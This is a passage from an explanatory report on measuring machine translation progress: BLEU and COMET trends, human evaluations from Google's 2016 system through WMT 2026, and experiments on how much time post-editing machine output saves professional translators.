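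But the best statistical system in 2015 was the syntax-based one, which scored 22.0. If the trend follows the best system available each year, scores rose by 0.85 points a year before 2016, and the neural system was about two years ahead of that trend. Neither estimate is robust, because a trend from 2013 to 2015 has just three data points. For instance, including 2016 in the phrase-based trend raises its slope to 0.4 points a year and reduces the neural system's lead from 15 years to about nine.

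The best available system is the right measure of whether research jumped, and by that measure 2016 was a good year but not an extraordinary one. Google's users saw a larger jump because their service stayed phrase-based until Google replaced it with a neural system. On the 2014 articles, Google's neural system scored 3.9 points above the phrase-based one, or about ten years of progress at 0.4 points a year. Google's claim to have improved more in one leap than in the previous ten years is therefore fairly plausible for its own product, assuming that the product had been improving about as fast as Edinburgh's systems. Google waited to switch until the neural method was clearly better and fast enough to run, so several years of gradual research progress reached the public all at once.

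After the switch, the best score on the 2014 test set rose from 20.7 in 2014 to 28.4 in 2017, or 2.6 points a year, about three times the earlier rate. Progress then slowed to less than 0.6 points a year, and the best score reached 30.1 in 2020. The older phrase-based method fell further behind. At WMT in 2018, one team's phrase-based baselines often scored more than ten points below its strongest neural systems, though by then few people were still trying to improve phrase-based systems.

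Scores therefore improved slowly, then quickly for about three years, then slowly again. The fast gains came from several separate inventions. Neural translation started at or below the level of the old method but improved faster. Anyone following the scores in 2015 could have predicted its rise, at least for German.

### How large a difference people notice

A difference in BLEU matters only if it corresponds to something people can see. The WMT results for 2016 give some idea of how large the difference has to be. Sennrich lists the BLEU scores of 15 English-German systems next to the ranks human raters gave them. Where the raters could not separate several systems, each gets a range, such as 5th to 10th. In the table, one system counts as clearly preferred to another if it ranks higher and their ranges don't overlap. The table leaves out one pair with identical scores.

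| Difference in BLEU | Pairs of systems | Higher score clearly preferred | No clear preference | Lower score clearly preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 17 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 points | 31 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points or more | 56 | 45 | 8 | 3 |

When two systems' BLEU scores differed by at least one point, people usually preferred the system with the higher score, but BLEU was a poor guide when the difference was smaller. These figures are rough because the pairs of systems overlap heavily, with each system appearing in 14 of them, and they cover only one language pair in one year. The raters' ranking also combined a great many comparisons of individual sentences, so someone reading a single web page would need a much larger difference to notice anything.

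Oddly, BLEU did no better at three points or more than at one to three. All 11 exceptions in the last row involve either a rule-based system from the company PROMT or one of two anonymous online services. PROMT's system scored only 23.4, but raters placed it level with systems that scored between 29 and 31. From English to Russian, it scored 22.3 but came first in WMT's human ranking by a wide margin, ahead of a system that scored 26.2. A rule-based system doesn't learn its wording from human translations, so its wording will often differ from the reference even when it is correct.

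BLEU can underrate neural systems for a similar reason. In 2016, Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 35.2 on Romanian to English and its neural system scored 33.9, but raters ranked the neural system joint first and the phrase-based one third. If this was common, the scores in the previous section understate how much quality improved in 2016, and the discontinuity was larger than two years of progress.

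Google tested the link between scores and ratings more directly. Wu and colleagues took a fully trained English-French system and used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce translations with high sentence-level BLEU scores. This raised the ensemble's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but people who compared 500 sentences side by side rated the retrained version 4.44 out of 6 on average, against 4.46 for the original. Moving from a phrase-based system that scored 37.0 to the original neural version had raised the average rating from 3.87 to 4.46, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the retraining should have raised the rating by about 0.14.

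Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that 0.81 points may be too little for people to notice, or that BLEU and perceived quality may simply differ. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Judging by the WMT table, the second is at least possible. The third wouldn't be surprising either, since a system trained to raise a score tends to exploit whatever the score measures badly. Google had enough doubts about this training step to leave it out when testing the system on its own production data.

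Larger differences in score do correspond to less work for editors. *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016) reports scores of 30.85 for the top system and 26.18 for the next at a 2015 competition on translating TED talks from English to German. The top system needed 26% less correction than the second. That is one case, and a point does not save a fixed amount of editing time in general. A gain from better word order might save an editor a lot of typing, while an equal gain from matching the reference's choice of synonyms would save none. A three-point gain could also make machine translation useful to editors in one language and leave it well short of useful in another.

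### Learned metrics

A learned metric uses a neural network instead of counting matches. COMET, the best known, takes the source sentence, the machine's output and the reference, converts them to vectors, and predicts the rating a person would give. It is trained on translations that people have rated. It can learn that "medicine" and "medication" mean much the same thing and that "never" and "always" don't, so it can avoid BLEU's worst failures.

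Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich showed in 2022 that COMET was also not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. When they used it to choose among a system's candidate translations, the chosen translations still contained such errors. Similarly, training Google's system for BLEU had raised its score without improving its human ratings. A wrong dose or company name can be among the most harmful errors in a document.

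COMET scores are also hard to compare over time. BLEU's formula is the same every year, but COMET scores are comparable only if the same version of the network produced them. A series going back to 2013 would therefore require running one version on the old systems' saved output. Even then, a network trained mainly on ratings of modern translations might wrongly score the typical mistakes of phrase-based systems.

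WMT no longer treats any automatic score as decisive. In 2025 its organizers used automatic metrics for a preliminary ranking of the systems and human ratings for the official one. They warned that the preliminary ranking might favor systems that had used similar metrics to select their own output.

The best systems are now so good that they are hard to test. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that human evaluators at WMT 2024 almost always rated the top systems' translations between 90 and 100, and that researchers considered the test sets too easy. When most systems score near the top of the scale, a large improvement on difficult text might barely change their scores. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* found that the best systems in 2026 can also be more accurate than the people who wrote the reference translations. When they are, BLEU penalizes them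 for avoiding the reference's mistakes.

The translation company Translated measures quality by how long its best professional translators take to check and correct each machine translation. It considers this a much better guide than BLEU or COMET, and says its figures show steady progress. The company sells machine translation, so it has an interest in that result, but editing time is closer to what a customer pays for than any count of matching words.

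## Human judgements of translation quality

Automatic scores are a cheap substitute for human ratings. Human ratings depend on who the raters are, how much of the text they see and what they have to do with it. Raters in 2016 judged Google's neural system to be much closer to human translators than its phrase-based system was, and raters in 2018 judged a Microsoft system to be level with human translators, but both groups saw only one sentence at a time. By 2025, raters who could see sentences in context scored the best machine translations above professional ones in most of the language pairs that WMT tested.

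### How people rate translations

The oldest method is to have people rate translations on a scale. Carroll's raters in 1966 scored intelligibility and loss of meaning separately. Later researchers scored much the same two qualities, calling them fluency (how naturally the translation reads) and accuracy or adequacy (how well it preserves the original's meaning). Others ask for a single score from 0 to 100. Scales are quick to use, but raters may apply them differently, with one giving 70 to a translation that another would give 85.

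In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two or more translations of the same text together and either scores each or picks the best. This makes small differences easier to notice. But a system can win most of its comparisons by a trivial margin, and the result doesn't show what was wrong with the losing translations.

Marking individual errors shows how serious each one is. Under the most detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels it minor or major. The translator gives no overall score, and a formula adds up the penalties. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, so a paragraph with three minor errors and one major one gets 8 penalty points. In the medicine leaflet, writing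 "medication" for "medicine" would add no penalty points and writing "always" for "never" would add at least 5, although BLEU gives the two sentences the same score.

WMT now mostly uses a faster version called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark errors as minor or major without classifying them by type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with those errors in mind. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes another variant, RATE, in which raters use five severity levels and score accuracy and fluency separately.

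Careful instructions don't guarantee that raters will agree. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports how closely raters' scores for the same passages correlated, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.96 among the three raters for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.23 among the 39 for Chinese and 0.28 among the 40 for Japanese, although the Chinese and Japanese raters were professional translators or linguists with experience of the task. A single rating is therefore weak evidence, and WMT averages several hundred for each system.

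### Google's 2016 evaluation

Google took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language pairs. Raters fluent in both languages saw three translations of each sentence, one by the old phrase-based system, one by the new neural system and one by a person. They scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes, and a 2 meant it missed significant parts.

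The first three columns of figures below are the average ratings that Wu and colleagues published. The last two follow from them.

| Language pair | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap to human closed | Share of gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 88% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 59% | 28% |
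| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Google's headline was that the new system reduced translation errors by 60%, but this was not a count of errors. The figure is the share of the gap to human translators that the neural system closed:

(neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

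For Chinese to English, this is (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) = 0.569 / 0.942 = 60%. The average over the six pairs in the paper's table is just under 70%, so the "average of 60%" in its abstract is too low. The paper gives "more than 60%" elsewhere, and Le and Schuster gave a range of 55% to 85% when they announced the system.

If the gap is measured to a perfect score of 6 instead, the neural system closed about a third of it on average. Comparing the system with human translators is reasonable, since they didn't average 6 either, but the result then depends on how good their translations were. If the human translations from Chinese had scored 5.0 instead of 4.636, the same neural system would have closed only 44% of the gap. Wu and colleagues compare their system with "average bilingual human translators", presumably a lower standard than specialist translators.

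The researchers also acknowledged other limits: the test's sentences were isolated and fairly simple, the raters didn't always understand them fully, and the researchers themselves disagreed with some of the scores. They left longer passages and difficult cases for later. Google also compared BLEU with human ratings for English-French, using news from WMT's 2014 set. Ratings were lower across the board there, and even the human translation averaged only 4.82. But the neural system closed 62% of the gap, almost the same as in Google's own sample, so the size of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on which of the two sets Google used.

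Google admitted that its system still dropped words, got names wrong, and produced sentences that didn't fit the rest of the page. Raters could catch the first two kinds of error, but they had little chance of noticing the third because they never saw the page.

The phrase-based system's ratings already averaged above 4, the level at which a sentence keeps most of its meaning, in five of the six language pairs. Only Chinese to English needed the neural system to pass 4. In 2015, an English speaker could usually get the gist of machine-translated French news but was much more likely to be lost reading Chinese news. Ratings varied widely between sentences, but the averages suggest that if machine translation first became good enough for gisting in 2016, it did so for Chinese and not for French or Spanish.

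### Microsoft's claim of parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft went further than Google in the paper *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of single sentences from WMT's 2017 news test on a scale of 0 to 100, and Microsoft's best systems reached parity with professional translations.

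Two groups of researchers soon repeated the comparison, using the translations Microsoft had published. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators whether they preferred the machine's version or the professional's. The translators sometimes saw single sentences and sometimes whole articles.

| Question and text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
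|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

Microsoft's result held up for the accuracy of single sentences, where the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead. With whole articles, the translators significantly preferred the human version. Some errors show only across sentences. A translated article might, for example, call the same company by three different names, each of which looks fine in its own sentence. But context can't be the only explanation, because the translators preferred the human version's fluency even in single sentences. They seem to have noticed awkwardness that the crowd workers missed or didn't mind.

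Antonio Toral and colleagues noted that half of the Chinese text in the test was originally English that had been translated into Chinese for WMT. Translated text tends to be simpler, and translating it back into English is easier than translating a Chinese journalist's own prose. They found that the human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's on the half first written in Chinese, but found no significant difference on the other half. They also showed raters the sentences in context and compared professional translators with non-experts. The professionals agreed with each other more and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations.

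Microsoft's claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. Its system was about as accurate as professional translators on single news sentences and roughly their equal on text originally written in English, but not on whole articles or on text originally written in Chinese. The definition of parity was also generous, because a small test or inconsistent raters can hide a real difference. Still, professional translators judged the machine's version more accurate for more than a third of the articles, which would have been hard to imagine with a phrase-based system.

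The dispute changed how researchers test machine translation. WMT now shows raters passages in the context of their documents and uses only texts originally written in the source language. Kocmi and colleagues cite both groups' work as the reason for the rule on source texts.

### Language models and professional translators

By 2024 the leading systems were large language models. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The two systems that tied with the human translation in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* were Claude 3.5 and one by the company Dubformer. Both were ahead of the human translation on accuracy but behind it on fluency.

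WMT made its 2025 test harder by using software to pick out difficult source texts and by adding automatic transcripts of YouTube videos and threads from the social network Mastodon. The organizers compared the systems with professional translations in 15 language pairs. They grouped the translations by which differences were statistically significant, so if a human translation fell outside the top group, at least one machine was clearly ahead of it.

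| Group of the human translation | Language pairs, WMT 2025 |
|---|---|
| Top | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

The human translation reached the top group in only six language pairs. It was the only translation in that group for Icelandic, where it beat the best machine by 20 points, and for Japanese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in 14 pairs.

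A machine that beats "the human translation" has beaten only one agency's work on one occasion. Different sponsors paid for the translations in different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality may vary. The Russian version was probably weak, since two AI judges gave it the lowest average score of the 13 human translations they checked. But the same judges scored the Ukrainian version highest, and human raters still ranked a machine translation above it. Poor human work therefore explains some of the machines' wins but probably not all.

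The 2025 results also showed the danger of choosing a winner by automatic scores. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that in 2026 people would evaluate every system, with no prior selection by metrics. The organizers also planned to show raters competing translations together, an approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) develops for error marking.

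Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results from the published ratings. Translations that people made from scratch ranked first among 44 systems. Machine translations that people had edited ranked second when each document counted equally, but eighth, behind six machine systems, when each passage counted equally. The ranks are approximate because raters didn't see every system on the same texts, and only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations.

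Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, which picked the most promising of several models' translations, covered all the language pairs, so it allows a rough comparison of people and machines on shared texts. People translating from scratch beat that entry by 5.7 points out of 100 on the passages they had in common. In the six pairs with human translations, six of the strongest machine systems beat it by an average of about 5.3. When each document counts equally, the margins are 11.3 for people and about 9 for the machines. Human translators are thus still slightly ahead in these languages, by less than a point on the first method and by two or three on the second.

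Icelandic may show how quickly the gap can shrink. The same six systems averaged about 82 in Icelandic in 2026, while the human translators averaged just under 84 across all the languages they worked in. The texts differed from those used the year before, so the 20-point gap may not have closed as completely as these scores suggest.

### Which texts are still difficult

In 2026, raters scored Kanojia and colleagues' machine entry about the same as human translation on software text and human post-editing on news. The machine entry scored 0.3 points higher in each case, well within the margin of error.

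Speech is harder for machines to translate, but it barely affected people translating from scratch, who scored 83.4 on spoken material and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on documents that were only text, but 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshots. This is partly because many systems work from an automatic transcript and repeat its mistakes, while raters compare the translation with the video. In 2025, the people who translated from Czech first corrected the transcripts against the videos. The scores therefore partly measure how well systems process audio and images, which better translation of the written words would not improve.

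Fiction got surprisingly high marks in 2025. The top English-to-Chinese translation scored 98.3 on a story, compared with 87.7 on news. Kocmi and colleagues suggest caution because they had too few stories to select difficult ones, and the English text was two chapters by an amateur writer. Raters who look for errors may also give nearly full marks to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice. ESA doesn't measure whether readers enjoyed the book, which a publisher of novels would want to know.

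Average scores are also a poor guide to the worst passages, which matter most when a translation is published unchecked. In 2025, at least one system produced a near-perfect translation for most passages, but even the best single system often scored below 90. Human checking evidently reduces the number of bad passages without eliminating them. In 2026, 10.8% of post-edited passages scored below 50, compared with 15.0% for Kanojia and colleagues' uncorrected entry.

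### Can raters still tell the difference?

In 2018, evidence that professional raters could tell a machine translation from a human one was enough to refute a claim of parity. It is no longer enough, because raters can tell the two apart and prefer the machine translation, as they did in nine of the 15 pairs in 2025. Where the overall scores are level, separate ratings of accuracy and fluency can still reveal a difference, as they did for the 2024 systems.

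AI judges might be an alternative to human raters, who disagree a lot. *Beyond Prompts* presents an AI judge that finds errors about as well as human experts, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

But AI judges can disagree with people, especially about human work. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human post-editing an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human raters put translation from scratch first. The paper suggests that the judge might reward polish, or that it might tolerate translations that stay close to the original's structure and penalize freer ones. Error counts by human raters give the polish explanation some support, since post-edited passages had fewer errors than those translated from scratch (0.81 against 1.22 per passage). However, post-edited passages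 had slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30), so a judge that rewards polish could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

### Languages with little training text

Results for languages with few existing translations now vary widely. In 2025 the best system scored 94.5 out of 100 from English into Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi spoken in India and Nepal, and the raters agreed well (0.85). The best score into Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, was 11.5. WMT's counts imply that a machine still ranked above the human translation into Maasai, but the raters' agreement was only 0.17, the lowest of any language, so this ranking means very little. Still, the low scores probably mean that Maasai speakers can't yet rely on machine translation.

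In 2026 the six strong systems averaged about 82 into Armenian, 81 into Kazakh and 76 into Belarusian. The Armenian and Kazakh scores are close to those for Icelandic and Korean, although scores in different languages come from different raters and partly different texts. Raters thought the output fairly good, but WMT had no human translations to compare it with in these three languages, so it is unclear whether a professional would have done better.

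Human raters are especially important for such languages because automatic metrics can fail completely. When Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose the best of many machine translations, 54 of the 198 documents chosen for Kazakh were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. Anyone who reads Kazakh would have noticed the error at once, but the metrics didn't check which language the text was in, and the text was fluent and matched the English.

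Older methods are still in use for the smallest languages. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a new system that translates Northern Sámi into English using dictionaries and translation rules. It also includes a paper on the limits of adapting language models to Ligurian and Ladin, two minority languages of Italy.

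## Experiments on the speed of post-editing

Firms that pay post-editors need to know how much time a better translation saves, which quality ratings don't measure. ALPAC's small trial in 1966 found that post-editing saved no time on average. Most experiments since 2000 have found a saving, usually between 10% and 40%. Replacing statistical output with neural output saved much less time than the 2016 ratings would suggest, even though editors had fewer changes to make.

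### What researchers measure

According to *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), most of these studies follow the translation researcher Hans Krings, who distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time a translator takes, in seconds per word or per segment (usually a sentence). Technical effort is how much the translator changes, which researchers measure by counting keystrokes or the fewest edits that would turn the machine's version into the finished one. Cognitive effort is how much thinking the work takes, which they estimate from pauses in typing, eye movements or what the editors report. Many studies also have reviewers check the finished translations, because an editor can save time by leaving mistakes in.

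Some studies report the gain in speed and others report the time saved, which makes the results look more different than they are. A translator who goes from 500 to 750 words an hour works 50% faster but saves a third of the time. In general, a speed gain of *g* saves *g* / (1 + *g*) of the time.

The result also depends on what the translator would otherwise do. Translating a sentence from scratch usually takes much longer than adapting a close match from a translation memory, so machine output can save a lot of time when there is no such match but be useless when there is one.

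### Statistical output on software texts

Evidence for rule-based systems was mixed. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Krings's 1994 study of appliance manuals, machine output cut translation time by 7% when translators worked with pen and paper but raised it by 20% when they used a computer.

The best-known test of a statistical system took place at the design software company Autodesk. For *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) trained a phrase-based system on the company's translations up to the end of 2008 and tried it on a random sample of new sentences from 2009. Twelve translators, three each for French, Italian, German and Spanish, translated some texts from scratch and then post-edited others, in a program that timed every sentence.

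All 11 translators whose work counted were faster at post-editing than at translating from scratch. (The twelfth was excluded for leaving formatting codes uncorrected.) Their speed rose by 74% on average, which saved 43% of the time. A 20-word sentence took about 105 seconds to translate and 63 seconds to post-edit. Individual speed gains ranged from 20% to 131%. Slower translators gained more, as in ALPAC's trial, though chance may explain part of this in both trials. Autodesk's reviewers, who didn't know which texts the machine had drafted, found mistakes in a smaller share of the post-edited sentences than of those translated from scratch.

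Several features of the experiment favored machine translation. The texts resembled the ones the system had learned from, and everyone post-edited second, after getting used to the program. Plitt and Masselot also dropped sentences that took more than five minutes, which made up only 1.6% of the sentences but 22% of the recorded time. Most of that time was probably breaks, but translators may have spent some of it thinking about difficult sentences. Still, post-editing saved around two-fifths of the time, which was enough for Autodesk to put the system into production years before neural translation.

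The program also recorded how the translators spent their time. When they translated from scratch, they spent 19% of their time typing and the rest pausing to read, think and look things up. Post-editing cut typing time by 70% and pauses by 31%. Because pauses had taken up so much more time than typing, they account for about two-thirds of the saving. Typing was then only 10% of post-editing time, so a better system that halved the typing and changed nothing else would have saved these editors another 5% of their time. The editor who made the most changes was also the fastest.

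### Neural output against statistical output

*A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017) compared phrase-based statistical and neural systems on material from online courses, mostly lecture subtitles and student forum posts. For each of four languages, two or three professional translators corrected a mixture of the two systems' translations of 1,000 English segments.

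German shows the gap between gains in quality and gains in speed most clearly. Translators who compared the outputs side by side preferred the neural one 80% of the time. BLEU rose from 41.5 to 61.2, and the number of segments that needed no change rose from 60 to 187. Yet average editing time fell only from 74.8 to 72.8 seconds per segment. The editors also had to rate each segment and label its errors, which may have broken their rhythm, but they did this for both systems.

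In *Comparing NMT and PBSMT for post-editing in-domain formal texts* (Álvarez, Badia and Oliver, 2021), four professionals corrected Spanish machine translations of 41 segments from a medical paper. Correcting the neural output took less than half as many keystrokes as correcting the phrase-based statistical output, a statistically significant difference, but the saving in time was small and not significant. Only two people edited each system's output, so differences between the editors could easily explain an apparent difference between the systems.

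In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada repeated a 2014 experiment with Google's new system. In the first version, 43 Japanese students of English corrected a statistical translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, 28 similar students corrected a neural translation of the same passage. Yamada did not time the students but asked them how hard the work felt, on a scale where translating from scratch was 100. The average was 75 for statistical output and 79 for neural output, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

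| Experiment | From English into | Change in edits, neural compared with statistical | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castilho and colleagues | German | −33% | −3% |
| Castilho and colleagues | Greek | −10% | −9% |
| Castilho and colleagues | Portuguese | −5% | −4% |
| Castilho and colleagues | Russian | −4% | +1% |
| Álvarez and colleagues | Spanish | −58% | −11% |
| Yamada | Japanese | −15% | Not measured |

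*Post-editing Neural Machine Translation versus Phrase-based Machine Translation for English–Chinese* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) reports a similar result. The 68 student translators did not always edit neural output significantly faster than phrase-based output, but they typed less and, unlike Yamada's students, needed less mental effort with the neural output.

The same researchers compared neural post-editing with translation from scratch in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019). Post-editing saved the thirty students more than three seconds a word on a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual, but the saving was not significant on brochures for Coca-Cola and Starbucks. The translations were equally accurate and fluent with both methods. Screen recordings showed that six students had machine-translated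 whole texts that they were told to translate from scratch, so the researchers excluded those texts.

### Why fewer edits saved so little time

Cutting keystrokes saves little time partly because typing is a small part of post-editing. If typing takes only a tenth of the time, as it did at Autodesk, then cutting keystrokes by a third saves about 3%, which is what happened in German. In the medical experiment, a 58% cut would save about 6%, not far from the observed 11%. This doesn't explain why thinking time hardly fell in German, even though three times as many segments needed no changes.

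The usual explanation is that errors in fluent text are harder to see. Castilho and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens if a student "wants to opt out of doing abortions". The statistical system's translation kept the meaning of "opt out", but its Greek was ungrammatical. The neural system produced a fluent Greek sentence in which the student wants to choose to do abortions. An editor would notice the bad grammar without looking at the English, but would have to compare the two texts to find the neural system's mistake. Castilho's translators reported that neural errors were harder to identify, while they noticed wrong word order quickly. Neural translation had more than halved the word order errors in German, so it had removed many of the errors that took the least time to find.

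Yamada's students also corrected a smaller share of the serious errors, 68% compared with about 78% in 2014. Their finished translations still contained fewer serious errors, an average of 3.2 instead of 6.9, because the neural version began with 10 instead of 31. The share they corrected may have fallen because the neural system made fewer obvious mistakes and the errors that remained were subtler. The result shows that editors' success in correcting one system's output is a poor guide to their success with the next.

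None of these experiments directly measured how long it takes to find a fluent error, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Sentence length also mattered. On segments of up to 20 words, Castilho's editors were 12% to 24% faster with neural output in German, Greek and Portuguese. On longer segments, they were slightly slower with it in German and Portuguese. Early neural systems were known to be weak on long sentences, which also take longest to check, so a few long sentences could cancel the time saved on many short ones.

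The mismatch is another reason not to predict time savings from automatic scores. *Post-Editing Neural Machine Translation vs. Translation Memory Segments* (Sánchez-Gijón, Moorkens and Way, 2019) cites a 2016 experiment in which each extra BLEU point cut editing time by 0.16 seconds a word from English to Spanish. At that rate, the German improvement of almost 20 points should have saved about three seconds a word, but it saved less than a quarter of a second. Castilho's BLEU scores are somewhat inflated because the references were corrected versions of the same machine output, but no plausible adjustment would account for such a large difference.

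### A bank's translators and a blind test

Läubli and colleagues found a much larger benefit at Migros Bank in Zurich. Four in-house translators, two into French and two into Italian, spent an hour on each of four German texts about finance. They used their normal software, with its translation memory and terminology database. For half of the texts, the software also offered neural translations of sentences that had no close match in the memory. This made the translators 60% faster into French and 9% faster into Italian. University lecturers scored the translations without knowing which had been produced with neural translation, and found the quality of those equal or very slightly better.

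Each language's average depends heavily on one translator, which makes the difference between the languages less impressive. One French translator sped up by 31% and one Italian translator by 32%, but the other French translator sped up by 87% and the other Italian translator slowed down by 8%. The Italian system had also learned from only half as much of the bank's own text, and the translator who slowed down produced above-average work, which may have taken extra care.

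The test by Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues appears to contradict this result. Eight professional translators corrected Spanish translations of sentences from software. About half the translations came from Microsoft's free neural system and the rest from a translation memory, and the translators did not know which were which. The machine translations needed fewer edits but took slightly longer to correct, at 22.5 seconds compared with 20.5, though the difference in time was not significant.

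But this experiment had a much tougher comparison, because about three-quarters of the sentences from the translation memory were human translations of source sentences at least 80% similar to the new one. At the bank, the software didn't offer machine output when it had a match that good, because adapting the match was considered more efficient. The null result therefore means that a free, general-purpose system had become about as useful a starting point as a person's translation of a very similar sentence. The system may still have saved time over translating from scratch.

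Even the two-second difference depends on a single edit. Most of the machine's sentences went quickly, but one took 303 seconds. Without it, the machine's average would be about 20.2 seconds, just below the memory's, although a fair comparison would also leave out the memory's slowest edit. The conditions of the blind test probably put both the machine and the memory at a disadvantage. Translators at the bank had whole documents, a system adapted to their subject and three months' practice with it, while the eight in the blind test had none of these. The blind test also hid the markings that normally show a translator which words in a memory match need attention, so the memory would probably have done better in real work.

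When an experiment has four or eight participants, its results depend heavily on who happens to be chosen. In *QE4PE*, a statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it accounted for the translator and the segment, but only 41% when it didn't. Läubli and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which editors differed more from one another than the competing machine translation systems did.

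### A month of real work at the European Commission

At the end of 2018, researchers collected a month of ordinary assignments from 20 translators at the European Commission. Twelve worked into French with a statistical system, which the Commission's translators still used for that language, and eight worked into Finnish with a neural one. They switched machine translation on for one half of each document and off for the other, and swapped the halves with each new document. The comparison covered only sentences without a good match in the translation memory, and these sentences contained less than half of the words.

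Machine translation saved 12% of the time in French and 14% in Finnish. Ten translators provided enough data for individual comparisons. The five Finnish ones all saved between 11% and 21%. Three of the French ones saved between 10% and 21%, while the other two lost 2% and 36%. The translator who lost 36% thought machine translation made no difference to speed. The number of edits was again a poor guide to the time taken. The Finnish translators made more edits than the French ones (41 per 100 words compared with 29) but saved at least as much time.

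These savings are far below Autodesk's 43%. One participant explained that typing is a very small part of translating such texts, and that understanding them and finding the right terminology matter much more. The finished text also had to meet a high standard, since many of the Commission's documents are legally binding. Translators could normally leave machine translation off when it didn't suit a document, and did so for about 30% of projects. In the experiment they had to use it for half of every document, which would make the measured saving smaller than in their usual work. However, all 20 were volunteers who already used machine translation regularly, and colleagues who avoided it might have gained less.

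The study also suggests how long it takes to check a sentence that needs no changes. Translators spent 3.2 seconds a word in French and 2.1 in Finnish on output they left unchanged. In Finnish, this was 34% of the time it took to translate from scratch, almost exactly the third that Infante's cost model assumes. The estimate is rough because the unchanged sentences were much shorter than average.

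### A fantasy novel in Catalan

Neural translation showed a clearer advantage over statistical translation in fiction, which few people had expected machines to help with. For *Translators’ Perceptions of Literary Post-editing using Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, Moorkens, Toral and colleagues (2018) had six literary translators work on the first chapter of *Warbreaker*, a fantasy novel. The translators worked through it ten sentences at a time, either translating from scratch or post-editing statistical or neural output. The researchers had trained both systems on novels.

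All six translators worked faster with the statistical system than from scratch, and faster still with the neural one. Läubli and colleagues and Terribile quote average speeds from the same experiment of 503 words an hour from scratch and 685 with neural output, a gain of 36%. The gain with the statistical system was 18%. Editing neural output therefore took about 13% less time than editing statistical output, a larger saving than in any language that Castilho and colleagues tested. Each translator used both systems on the same chapter, so differences between people are less likely to distort this comparison than the medical one.

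Even so, all six preferred to translate from scratch, and seeing how much time they had saved didn't change their minds. They felt that the machine's wording tied them to a literal translation, and that working sentence by sentence kept them from reshaping a passage. If they were right, they saved some of that time by accepting worse style, which timings can't measure.

### Commercial records

Companies have recorded far more post-editing than any experiment could. Terribile analyzed records from the translation company TranslateMedia covering January 2019 to June 2021. In that period, 879 translators and revisers working in 11 language pairs produced 66 million words of human translation and 24 million words of post-edited neural output. Post-editing was usually faster than human translation, but speeds varied so much that Terribile warns against relying on averages. The number of edits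 did not correlate strongly with speed, although some agencies use it to measure productivity or set pay.

These records are extensive but still have problems. TranslateMedia's managers chose which jobs to post-edit partly by how well machines handled the subject and language, so the post-edited jobs were probably easier for a machine than the rest. Most were marketing texts. The software also deleted any pause of more than two minutes, including time translators spent reading a client's instructions or researching a term.

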